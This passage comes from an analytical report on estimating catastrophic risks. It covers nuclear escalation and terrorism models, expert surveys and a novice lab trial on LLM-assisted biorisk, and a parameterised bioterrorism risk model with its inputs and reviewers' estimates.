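The 2.0% in the first row is 0.38 × 3.4% + 0.62 × 1.1%. If China conquered Taiwan and Washington sent no nuclear weapons to the region, the network's estimate of the risk would be 1.1%, the same as if there had been no war, which is hard to believe. Participants in the Carnegie workshop on China generally thought that a threat to the Chinese regime, such as a lost war over Taiwan, would be especially likely to lead to escalation. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled only one route and left out others, including cyber operations and false warnings. They advise against reading their results as standalone estimates of nuclear risk,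 so a leader should not take 2.0% as the risk of nuclear war if China seizes Taiwan.

A large conditional increase may still add little to the overall risk. An overall risk of 1.3% implies that the chance of a deployment is about 9%, although rounding makes anything from 4% to 13% possible. At 9%, deployment scenarios contribute only about 0.3 of the 1.3 percentage points. Preventing every deployment would therefore reduce the risk to 1.1% at best. The reduction could be smaller because Washington would be most likely to deploy nuclear weapons in crises that were already dangerous, so part of the difference between 1.1% and 3.4% may come from the crisis rather than the weapons.

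### Attackers who adapt

Terrorism poses a difficulty that accidents do not, because attackers can observe a defence and choose another method. The US Department of Homeland Security completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006, following a presidential directive. Its analysts used an event tree, a branching diagram in which each path is one possible attack. The branches included which group attacks, which disease agent it chooses, whether it obtains the agent and how it spreads it. Experts supplied many of the probabilities, and the analysts multiplied them along each path and combined the result with estimated deaths.

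The National Research Council reviewed this method in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). Its committee recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected its faults. The main fault was that the analysts assigned fixed probabilities to terrorists' choices, as if those choices were random events. The committee wanted models of intelligent adversaries who watch American preparations and pursue their own goals.

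Suppose terrorists have a 60% chance of choosing agent A, which would kill 10,000 people, and a 40% chance of choosing agent B, which would kill 8,000. The expected toll of an attack is 9,200. The government then stockpiles a vaccine that cuts the deaths from agent A to 1,000. If the model keeps the probabilities fixed, the expected toll falls to 0.60 × 1,000 + 0.40 × 8,000 = 3,800, a reduction of 59%. If the terrorists learn of the vaccine and switch to agent B, the toll is 8,000, a reduction of only 13%.

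A model that assumes a fixed number of attacks can also understate the value of a defence, because terrorists who see that their preferred method will fail may give up. In either case, the probability that terrorists use a given method depends on what the defender does.

The department's current method is much larger. According to the National Academies committee's 2024 report, it covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with three categories of terrorist organisation and hundreds of agents, materials and devices, and generates millions of scenarios. It allows for terrorists acquiring a state's nuclear device but does not model the state's actions, and it leaves insider threats at nuclear facilities to other agencies. The committee did not evaluate the quality of the department's results. Having so many scenarios makes it less likely that analysts have overlooked a type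 of attack, but the model accounts for adaptation only if the attackers' choices change with the defences.

### Nuclear terrorism: similar models, opposite results

In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 specialists in nonproliferation and national security, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*. Their average estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years was 29%, and the median was 20%. Most thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry it out. The survey also put the combined risk of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack over ten years at up to 70%.

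A combined figure like that depends on how closely the risks are related. If two possible attacks each have a 30% chance of happening and are unrelated, the chance of at least one is 51%. If the same conditions would bring about both, the chance may be as low as 30%. Treating risks with shared causes as independent makes a catastrophe look too likely when any one of several attacks would be enough, but too unlikely when every step must succeed.

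Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security scholar at Harvard, published *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* in 2006. He estimated how many groups might try to get a nuclear weapon or the material for one, how often they would try, and by which route: theft by outsiders, theft by insiders, the black market or a gift from a state. He then multiplied by the chances that an attempt would succeed and that the group could turn what it obtained into a working bomb and deliver it. His illustrative inputs gave a risk of 29% over ten years. This matches the average in Lugar's survey but hardly confirms it, because Bunn's inputs were also judgements.

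John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, used the same kind of multiplication in *Atomic Obsession* (2010). He listed 20 hurdles a terrorist group would have to clear, including obtaining the uranium, recruiting skilled people without being betrayed, building the bomb and transporting it to the target. With a 50% chance at each hurdle, the chance of clearing all 20 is less than 1 in a million. At one in three, which he considered more realistic, it is about 1 in 3.5 billion.

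Bunn and Mueller reach opposite results largely because they set up the calculation differently. Bunn counted repeated attempts by several groups, while Mueller's best-known figures are for one attempt. But 100 attempts at 1 in a million each have a combined chance of only about 0.01%, so the number of attempts explains little of the gap. The number of steps matters more. Three steps at 50% each give 12.5%, but an analyst who divides the same task into 20 steps must give each one about 90% to get the same answer. People do not usually raise their estimates this much when a task has more steps, because 50% seems a natural guess for any difficult step.

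Mueller's hurdles are also not independent. Suppose one group in 1,000 is highly capable, with a 90% chance of clearing each hurdle, and the rest have a 50% chance. A randomly chosen group then has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of success, more than 100 times Mueller's figure, and almost all of that chance comes from the capable group. A single accomplice can also remove several hurdles at once. Insiders committed or assisted every theft of highly enriched uranium or plutonium whose circumstances are known, according to the National Academies committee. A state that handed over a finished weapon would remove even more hurdles, although many analysts think no dictator would give terrorists such power and risk retaliation.

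None of this shows that Bunn was right, because his result depends on how many groups are seriously trying to get nuclear weapons and how often they try, and there is little evidence on either. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear weapons, but neither is known to have come close. Serious sellers and buyers of bomb material are so rare that researchers cannot study them as they would a drug market.

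No terrorist nuclear attack occurred in the following decade, but this is only weak evidence against Bunn's estimate. The chance of a decade without an attack was 71% if his figure was right and 100% if the risk was zero, so the outcome favours a risk near zero by only 1.4 to 1. Governments also improved the security of nuclear material during those years, so the risk may have started near Bunn's estimate and then fallen.

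### The reasonable worst case in Britain

To plan for emergencies, British government officials describe a *reasonable worst-case scenario* for each risk in the National Risk Register. This is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. They estimate how likely the scenario is and how much harm it would do. In recent editions, they assess the likelihood of malicious attacks over two years and of other risks over five. The register's five likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%.

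This gives ministers a probability for the scenario and an estimate of what would follow, whereas the leaked American estimate of 2022 covered only what would follow. The register's bands also suit rare catastrophes better than the Probability Yardstick, because they divide the Yardstick's "remote chance" range into three.

A "reasonable worst case" is easy to mistake for a forecast. In July 2009, British planners gave 65,000 deaths as the reasonable worst case for the swine flu pandemic, which killed 457 people in the UK. The figure was not a prediction, and hospitals needed it to know what they might have to handle, but the low death toll made it look like a false alarm.

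A single scenario can also direct preparations toward the wrong event. Before 2020 the main British pandemic scenario was influenza, and in 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single reasonable worst cases. The National Academies committee similarly criticized American officials who plan around the worst or the most likely case. It argued that a wider set of scenarios would give leaders more options and a better chance of noticing a rare catastrophe before it happens. The objection is stronger for terrorism, since attackers may choose a method because nobody has prepared for it.

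### What the National Academies concluded

The cryptographer Martin Hellman proposed that prestigious scientific bodies estimate how often nuclear deterrence could be expected to fail. According to Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory that works for the US government, his proposal ultimately led Congress to require the National Academies study of nuclear risk. The study committee did not estimate that rate. It concluded in 2023 that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism, that many interdependent factors could lead to either, and that different methods suit different purposes.

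The committee's 2024 report, a public version of a restricted one, found few government attempts to assess the overall risk of nuclear war or terrorism. The main one for war was a qualitative tool at US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces. Its analysts update an assessment of each nuclear-armed adversary daily, and officers briefed the results directly to the president at least twice early in the Ukraine crisis. The tool's official scope excludes accidental launches, minor conflicts and newer technologies such as AI. Other agencies either dismissed this tool and the Homeland Security model or did not know about them.

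Most officials who make nuclear policy instead combine intelligence reports with their own judgement. The National Academies committee accepts that this is fast enough for a crisis, but warns that it is prone to bias and groupthink. It also leaves a gap in conditional estimates, because long-standing oversight rules keep US intelligence agencies from analysing how an adversary would interact with American plans and choices. An intelligence estimate of what Russia would do after a collapse must therefore leave the American response vague or assume one, and someone outside the agencies has to supply the missing part.

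The committee concluded that the government has no capability to analyse the risk of nuclear use across all the agencies involved, and that building one would support better decisions. It suggested starting with a shared set of scenarios, which officials could adapt for a crisis or an exercise. The scenarios would be useful even without probabilities.

### Whether the numbers are worth having

Leaders cannot avoid judging these risks. A president who withholds long-range missiles for fear of nuclear war is acting on some estimate of how likely that war is, and advisers can challenge the estimate more easily if it is an explicit number. Kwong and colleagues argue that abandoning forecasts would only let analysts and policymakers ignore how poorly they understand escalation.

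Analysts can also calculate how likely an event would have to be to justify a policy. Suppose a programme to secure nuclear material costs $1 billion and would halve the risk of a terrorist attack that would do $1 trillion of damage. The programme is worth funding if the risk over its lifetime is above 0.2%, because half of 0.2% of $1 trillion is $1 billion. Bunn's 29% is far above that threshold and Mueller's odds are far below it. But an official who gives Bunn only a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise treats the risk as zero, should still pay for the programme, because 1% of 29% is 0.29%, which is above the threshold.

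Sceptics can reply that this reasoning rewards whoever publishes the highest estimate. If a 1% chance of being right is enough to justify a billion dollars, the official needs a good reason to choose 1% over 0.1%, and there is no track record to provide one. They can add that the final number often depends on who attended the workshop, how many steps the organisers included and which average they used, none of which a leader learns from hearing "1.3%".

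The sceptics are right to distrust estimates of the level of risk. Experts' estimates of the chance of nuclear war differ by many orders of magnitude, so any single figure is too unreliable to decide a policy that depends on it. The estimates are more useful for finding out why advisers disagree and whether a decision would still be sound if the more alarmed advisers were right. Kwong and colleagues recommend that decision-makers ask for the range of individual estimates behind any agreed figure, and ask each adviser, separately if possible, which route to nuclear war they consider most likely. Advisers who all say 10% but describe different routes disagree about where the risk comes from, and a policy that blocks only one of those routes may leave most of the risk in place.

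## Expert surveys on catastrophic AI misuse

Surveys on AI misuse collect the same kind of conditional estimate as the nuclear workshops did, but some of their conditions, such as a test score or the result of a laboratory trial, can be met within months. Researchers can therefore sometimes see what happens to an estimate once its condition is met, which was impossible with the encirclement at Kherson.

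The most detailed surveys concern biology. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now outscore specialists on many written biology tests, and researchers worry that these models could help someone cause an epidemic.

### A test score as the condition

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

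The participants answered again under 13 scenarios about what LLMs could do. In one of them, an LLM matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. In that scenario, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%, and the superforecasters' answers were similar.

The institute calls the 0.3% a baseline, but the experts gave it without assuming anything about AI, so it should already include some chance that an LLM reaches the score. If an expert gave this a 5% chance of happening by early 2026, the date in the question, it would contribute 0.05 × 1.5%, or 0.075 percentage points, and the risk if no LLM reached the score would be about 0.24%. An expert who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if an LLM reaches the score can't give the LLM more than a 20% chance of reaching it, because 0.20 ×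 1.5% equals 0.3%. Most participants were well within that limit, since they did not expect an LLM to match the virologists until after 2030.

In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in that case, and at 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. AI companies would have to protect their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), and the law would have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added.

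The safeguards might achieve less than that. Governments that require screening probably take other precautions against epidemics too, and an expert who imagines such governments may attribute the effect of those precautions to the two safeguards. This difference between observing a condition and bringing it about also affected the estimates for a collapsing front.

Oddly, the experts gave a higher risk for the test score than for half of non-experts making a live virus, which sounds far more dangerous. The difference of a quarter of a percentage point may be noise, since there were only 46 experts. The experts may also have treated the score as a sign of other abilities. Someone who expected that score in the 2030s and had to imagine it in early 2026 was imagining much faster AI progress in general.

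### When the condition comes true

The condition had come true by April 2025. Working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top virologists on the test. Justen (2025) separately evaluated 27 models in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* and found that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on a text-only part of the same test.

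If an expert gave an estimate of 1.5% conditional on a model reaching this score, and then learns only that a model has reached it, the expert's overall estimate should rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. The 0.3% is out of date because it was an average over possible futures, and in most of them no model reached the score so soon.

But the experts also learned that the condition occurred early, about a year before the date in the question and at least five years before most of them expected it. This suggests that AI is advancing faster than they thought, which is a reason to estimate a risk above 1.5%.

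They could also learn that the condition had been met without the things that made it alarming. Suppose an expert thinks an LLM with this score has a 60% chance of being able to guide a beginner through real laboratory work, and puts the risk of an epidemic at 2.3% if it can and 0.3% if it can't. The conditional estimate is then 0.60 × 2.3% + 0.40 × 0.3% = 1.5%. If later evidence cuts the 60% to 10%, the estimate falls to 0.10 × 2.3% + 0.90 × 0.3% = 0.5%, even though the condition still holds.

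An expert who still said 0.3% after April 2025 was therefore not necessarily inconsistent, but should have been able to name the evidence that offset the increase. Asking the same 46 experts again would have been the best way to find out whether they had such evidence.

### The next survey

Some months later, the institute asked a similar question of a different panel, made up of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that this panel's median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as before o3 and a fifth of what the first panel's conditional estimate would suggest.

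The second survey defined the event more broadly, counting an outbreak if it caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. This should have raised the estimate, which makes the low figure harder to explain. Both accidental and deliberate releases counted, so even the 0.3% is not purely an estimate of misuse.

The make-up of the panel is a better but still partial explanation. The 0.3% and 1.5% came from experts alone, while superforecasters made up almost two-fifths of the second panel. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament generally gave lower figures for catastrophic biological risks than biorisk experts did. But the two groups gave similar answers in the 2025 study, so adding superforecasters should not by itself have cut the estimate to a fifth of its earlier level.

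Much of the difference could also be due to chance. A quarter of the second panel gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more. Because the middle half of the answers spans a factor of 200, another panel of 77 people could easily have a different median.

The form of the question probably mattered too. The first panel estimated the risk with and without each capability, and asking for both suggests that the capability ought to make a difference. The second panel's first question was about the world as it was, which already included o3, and some members may not have thought about the virology test at all. Others may have known about the result and decided that a written test is weak evidence of what people can do in a laboratory, which a trial was already under way to measure.

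### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the trial for Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but no LLMs, while the other could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

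The participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 to complete tasks without human guidance. Three core tasks represented the main stages of making a virus and used a type that cannot reproduce by itself. The scientists who checked the results did not know which group each participant was in.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
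| Median forecast before the results | 12% | 27% |

The number of people who succeeded differed by only one between the groups, so the trial does not show that LLMs made novices worse. Active Site notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. The data are compatible with anything from LLMs cutting the success rate to a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

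The partial results slightly favoured LLMs. In the LLM group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and the LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They built this model after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

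Beginners may also have got less out of the models than more skilled users would. Two-fifths of the LLM group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. A real attacker might have laboratory training or more than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. However, the participants received a fully equipped laboratory and all their materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

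The models used in the trial are now old. Active Site plans to repeat it, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

### What the forecasters got wrong

Before the results came out, all three groups on the second panel expected LLMs to help. The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, with median forecasts of 8% without LLMs and 16% with them. The virologists were furthest away, at 30% and 40%. Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may matter more than subject knowledge for predicting such trials, but they call the result noisy, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

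The ranking of forecasters also depends on which quantity is scored. The superforecasters' medians imply that LLMs would double the success rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of a third. The pooled estimate is that LLMs multiply the success rate by about 1.4, so the virologists were closer on uplift, which is the quantity that matters for AI policy. But they were badly wrong about how many beginners would succeed, with or without LLMs.

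The first panel underestimated AI. Its members expected LLMs to take years longer than they did to match virologists on a written test, whereas the second panel expected LLMs to be more useful in a laboratory than they proved to be. So a leader can't correct such forecasts by assuming that panels always err in the same direction.

There is also no agreement on whom to ask. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered subject experts the most valid source of estimates, but because experts are scarce, they proposed forecasters as a partial substitute. They also discussed using LLMs to simulate experts, which worried some of them because the method is new and there is little evidence that it works. Human experts' answers are an uncertain standard for judging simulated ones, because groups of experts disagree with one another.

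### How the trial changed the estimates

Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results and the other members' forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, but this drop is uncertain because Parry and colleagues give the first-round median for all 77 as 0.3% in their text and 0.2% in a chart.

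A small change was reasonable because the panel's median forecasts had implied that LLMs would make success 2.25 times as likely, and the trial was too small to rule that out. The trial was better evidence that the tasks are hard for beginners with or without AI.

The estimates also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues see this as growing consensus, but people who have read one another's estimates may converge without becoming more accurate. The Carnegie workshops on nuclear escalation kept estimates private for that reason.

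Parry and colleagues also collected new conditional estimates by asking the panel to imagine that someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models.

| Imagined share of the LLM group completing the core tasks | Median risk of a large outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

In the middle row, 5% of the internet-only group still succeed, so LLMs have made success five times as likely, but the estimated risk only roughly doubles, from 0.3% to 0.7%. One possible explanation is that a third of the original risk comes from people whose success depends on such help, and only that third grows fivefold. The total is then 2/3 + 5 × 1/3, or 2.3 times the original risk, which matches the estimated rise. Laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists could make up much of the other two-thirds. Few of the panel's members can have reasoned in exactly this way,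 but the calculation shows that a fivefold uplift need not mean a fivefold risk. The institute also helped to run a forecasting survey for *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a risk model that uses similar judgements.

The panel thought a result like 25% was unlikely. Its median forecast for the LLM group was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. The 0.7% therefore adds little to the panel's overall estimate, but it gives officials a figure to start from if a new trial has a surprising result. They would still have to ask what else had changed, as with o3.

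The last row helps explain the puzzle of the two panels. The first panel put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and the second put it at 1.3% if half of a trial's participants completed the core tasks. These conditions differ, but most of the second panel thought success at one would be strongly associated with success at the other. The two medians come from small groups and could agree by chance. If the agreement is real, the panels had similar views about what would happen if beginners became capable, but differed over whether a high test score meant beginners were about to become capable. After the trial, the second panel had better evidence on that point than the first panel had.

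### A panel that put the risk above 10%

A much larger survey produced far higher estimates. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The experts judged 24 kinds of risk over the next five years.

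One of these was the use of AI for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. On average, the experts gave it a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe under "business as usual", in which governments and companies carry on as they were. The figure fell to 12% under "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Both estimates are conditional, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely either scenario was, so the survey gives no overall estimate.

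| | Forecasting Research Institute | Parry and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Human-caused epidemic | Human-caused outbreak | Catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks |
| Threshold | Over 100,000 deaths | At least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | For example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses |
| Period | 2028 | 2028 | Five years to September 2030 |
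| Average | Median | Median | Mean |
| Estimate | 0.3%; 1.5% if an LLM matches top virologists | 0.3%, then 0.2% | 21%; 12% with mitigations |

The 21% is 70 times the 0.3% in the other surveys, but much of that gap arises because the 21% covers five years and the 0.3% covers one. If the risk is the same every year, the 21% for business as usual is about 4.6% a year, or 15 times the 0.3%. The 12% for the scenario with mitigations is about 2.5% a year, or 8 times the 0.3%.

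The definition of the event probably explains much of the rest. The Delphi panel's threshold for deaths was ten times as high, which should have lowered its estimate. But its definition also included the collapse of democratic norms and purely financial damage, with a threshold one-tenth of that in the institute's second survey. The category covered autonomous weapons and malicious software as well as biology. A wave of cyberattacks that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count. If epidemics contributed 0.3% a year, all the other routes together would have to contribute about 4.3%. This figure is high, but it reflects cybercrime and war as much as mass killing.

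Using the mean also raises the result, because a few high estimates can pull it up without affecting the median. If five of the 77 people in the institute's second survey had answered 20%, that panel's mean would have been at least 1.3%, more than four times its median. The choice of average matters most when experts disagree sharply, as Saeri and colleagues report theirs did about how likely catastrophes were.

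The response format may have had a similar effect. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so someone with no idea who spread the points evenly would give catastrophe a 20% chance. The experts' averages varied from one risk to another, so they did not simply do that. But people tend to put a few points on any level they are shown, and even with mitigations, none of the 24 risks had an estimated chance of catastrophe below 5%.

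Finally, the panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who rated only the subjects in which they claimed expertise. Some had put themselves forward, and 20% of the 826 invitees the researchers could track completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues accept that people who answer such surveys may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. The range they report around the 21%, from 15.1% to 27.5%, shows how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, but does not account for either tendency.

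These differences could plausibly account for the whole gap, so the surveys do not contradict each other. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require asking both panels the same question. An official who heard only that experts see a 21% chance of catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons might picture an engineered epidemic, for which the other panels' estimates were far lower. Adding the 21% to the 21.5% that the experts gave for "dangerous capabilities" would risk counting the same catastrophe twice, because an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could fall under both headings.

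The scenarios also differ in how much they can guide a decision. The mitigations in the Delphi study reduced its estimate by about two-fifths, and the safeguards in the institute's first survey reduced its estimate by about two-thirds. Saeri and colleagues kept their description of the mitigations short to avoid steering the answers, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. The institute's experts judged two specific measures, mandatory screening of DNA orders and protection against jailbreaking. A government can adopt those measures and later check whether companies comply, but it would have to guess which policies the Delphi panel had in mind.

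## Models that turn AI test results into risk estimates

An expert who estimates the risk of an epidemic from an AI system's test score has to judge several things at once, including what the system would enable people to do, how many would try and how much harm they would cause. Risk models ask about each of these separately and multiply the answers:

expected harm per year = potential attackers × share who try in a year × chance of success × harm if they succeed

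The modeller estimates every term twice, with and without the AI capability. Suppose 10,000 people can attempt a certain fraud, 1 in 1,000 of them tries each year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $20 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If an AI system doubles both the number of people who can try and the chance of success, the expected loss rises to $40 million a year, an uplift of $30 million, conditional on the system having the capability.

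### A model with six parameters

In 2025 Luca Righetti of GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI policy, published a model of this kind in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. It covers attacks by "lone wolves", meaning one to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. It estimates the risk that a virus they made causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model excludes accidents, states and larger groups, so Righetti suggests reading its results as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI with such capabilities.

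The condition has two parts. In a randomised trial, AI must raise by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. Graduates using AI must also be able to write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. If AI systems cross both thresholds and nobody adds safeguards, Righetti estimates that the annual probability of a lone-wolf epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02–1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15–13%).

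The table shows five of the six parameters. Where AI changes an input, the second number is the value with AI.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the necessary money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Of those, would also succeed outside ideal conditions | 67% | 26% | 26% |
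| Of those, would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The sixth parameter is the number of deaths if an epidemic occurs, about 2.5 million.

For the PhDs, the baseline calculation is 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 = 20,100 people who could carry out an attack. Multiplying by 0.3 per million gives a 0.6% chance of an attack each year, and multiplying that by 20% gives a 0.12% chance of an epidemic. The graduates add 0.03% and everyone else 0.01%, for a total of 0.16%. With AI, the three groups contribute 0.24%, 0.69% and 0.21%, for a total of 1.14%.

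Righetti's results tables label the third row's parameter as the share who "would still be caught" or stopped, but it is defined elsewhere as the share who succeed. Someone who followed the label would use success rates of 33% for PhDs and 74% for everyone else. The baseline would hardly change, at 0.18%, because the error lowers the risk from PhDs and raises the risk from everyone else, so a reader who checked only the baseline would probably miss the mistake. The estimate with AI would more than double, to 2.7%, because most of the added risk comes from people without PhDs.

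The value in that row for people without PhDs also varies, from 26% in Righetti's main results to 33% in the summary and 50% in the discussion of the parameter. At 50%, the probability with AI would be about 2.0%.

### What drives the increase

The trial would measure only one of the changes in the table, the rise in the graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11%. Making the changes one at a time shows how much the risk estimate depends on the others.

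| Change, added to those above it | Annual probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' laboratory success doubles | 0.59% |
| Everyone else's laboratory success rises tenfold | 0.69% |
| People without PhDs become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

About a third of the increase comes from the effect that the trial would measure. The rest comes from Righetti's judgements that an AI system able to teach graduates would probably help PhDs too, and that more people would try if they knew AI had improved their chances. Both judgements are plausible, but even a successful trial could leave them untested.

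Doubling willingness adds 0.45 percentage points as the last item on the list, but it would add only 0.04 on its own, with no change in anyone's skill. Righetti warns that ignoring this interaction between willingness and skill could lead to a large underestimate.

Righetti keeps the chance of success outside the laboratory at 26% even when AI crosses the threshold for attack plans. Anyone who can make a virus without AI is likely to be unusually capable or persistent, and so better than average at the practical side of an attack. People who can make one only with AI's help would be less capable on average, but Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning roughly makes up for this. If AI crossed only the laboratory threshold, the chance of success outside the laboratory should presumably fall below 26%.

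### Why the table does not give exactly 1.0%

Rounding explains part of the difference between 1.14% and the published figure. For instance, the 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic is rounded up from 16%, the product of three judgements.

The other reason is that Righetti used *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws a value for each input from its range of plausible values, multiplies them and records the result. It repeats this 100,000 times. The headline figure is the median of the results, and the 5th and 95th percentiles give the range. When the input ranges are lopsided, the median can differ from the product of the inputs' central values.

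This makes a large difference to the death toll. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths a year, but Righetti reports 2,000. The 2,000 is a median, while the 2.5 million is evidently an average. The range for deaths in an epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million. With a lognormal distribution, the lopsided shape that Righetti often assumes, half of such epidemics would kill fewer than a million people, but a few enormous ones would raise the average to about 2.7 million.

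Righetti calls the 2,000 "expected deaths", a term that usually means the average. The published range for annual deaths is 146 to 35,000, and a lognormal distribution with that range would have an average of roughly 9,000. An official comparing the cost of a safeguard with the lives it would save should normally use the average, since preventing rare, enormous epidemics is much of the reason to have the safeguard.

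### How good the inputs are

Righetti's strongest evidence is for the number of people in each group, based largely on education and income statistics, and for the severity of epidemics, based on historical data. The estimates of laboratory success are weaker, as they draw on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, in which answers to this question differed by several orders of magnitude.

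The survey also suggested that success depends heavily on persistence. Its median answers imply that 63% of the graduates who would succeed without AI would keep trying for at least a year. But Righetti estimates that only about 32% of people who put in a month of effort would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. To raise the overall success rate much, AI would therefore have to help people before most of them give up.

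The share of people who would try is the hardest input to estimate. Past cases suggest about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year, and a comparison with plots to assassinate American presidents suggests about 0.1. Some survey answers were as high as 100, but Righetti thinks these may reflect a misunderstanding of the question. Public records may miss most attempts. They show about 0.3 incidents a year involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year had such intentions.

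An error in this input would change both estimates by the same factor. If every group were ten times less willing to attack than Righetti assumes, the baseline would fall to 0.015% and the estimate with AI to 0.1%. AI would still multiply the risk by about seven, but the increase would be less than 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.85. The sevenfold rise is therefore more reliable than either probability, but a government deciding how much to spend on safeguards needs the increase in percentage points.

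### What the reviewers estimated

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Each gave a range for every parameter, saw the model's result, and could then give a final estimate that differed from it.

| | Baseline | Both thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| All 11 reviewers, median | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
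| The six experts, median | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |

The estimates are similar but not independent. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning before they answered, which probably drew them toward the draft's numbers. They also disagreed more than the medians suggest, since some gave ranges that did not overlap.

The experts expected AI to triple the risk, while Righetti expected a sevenfold increase. Much of the difference comes from their estimates of how many people could make a virus and succeed outside the laboratory. Righetti estimated that this number would rise from 89,000 to 981,000, while the median expert estimated a rise from 75,000 to 350,000.

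### Nine models of cyberattacks

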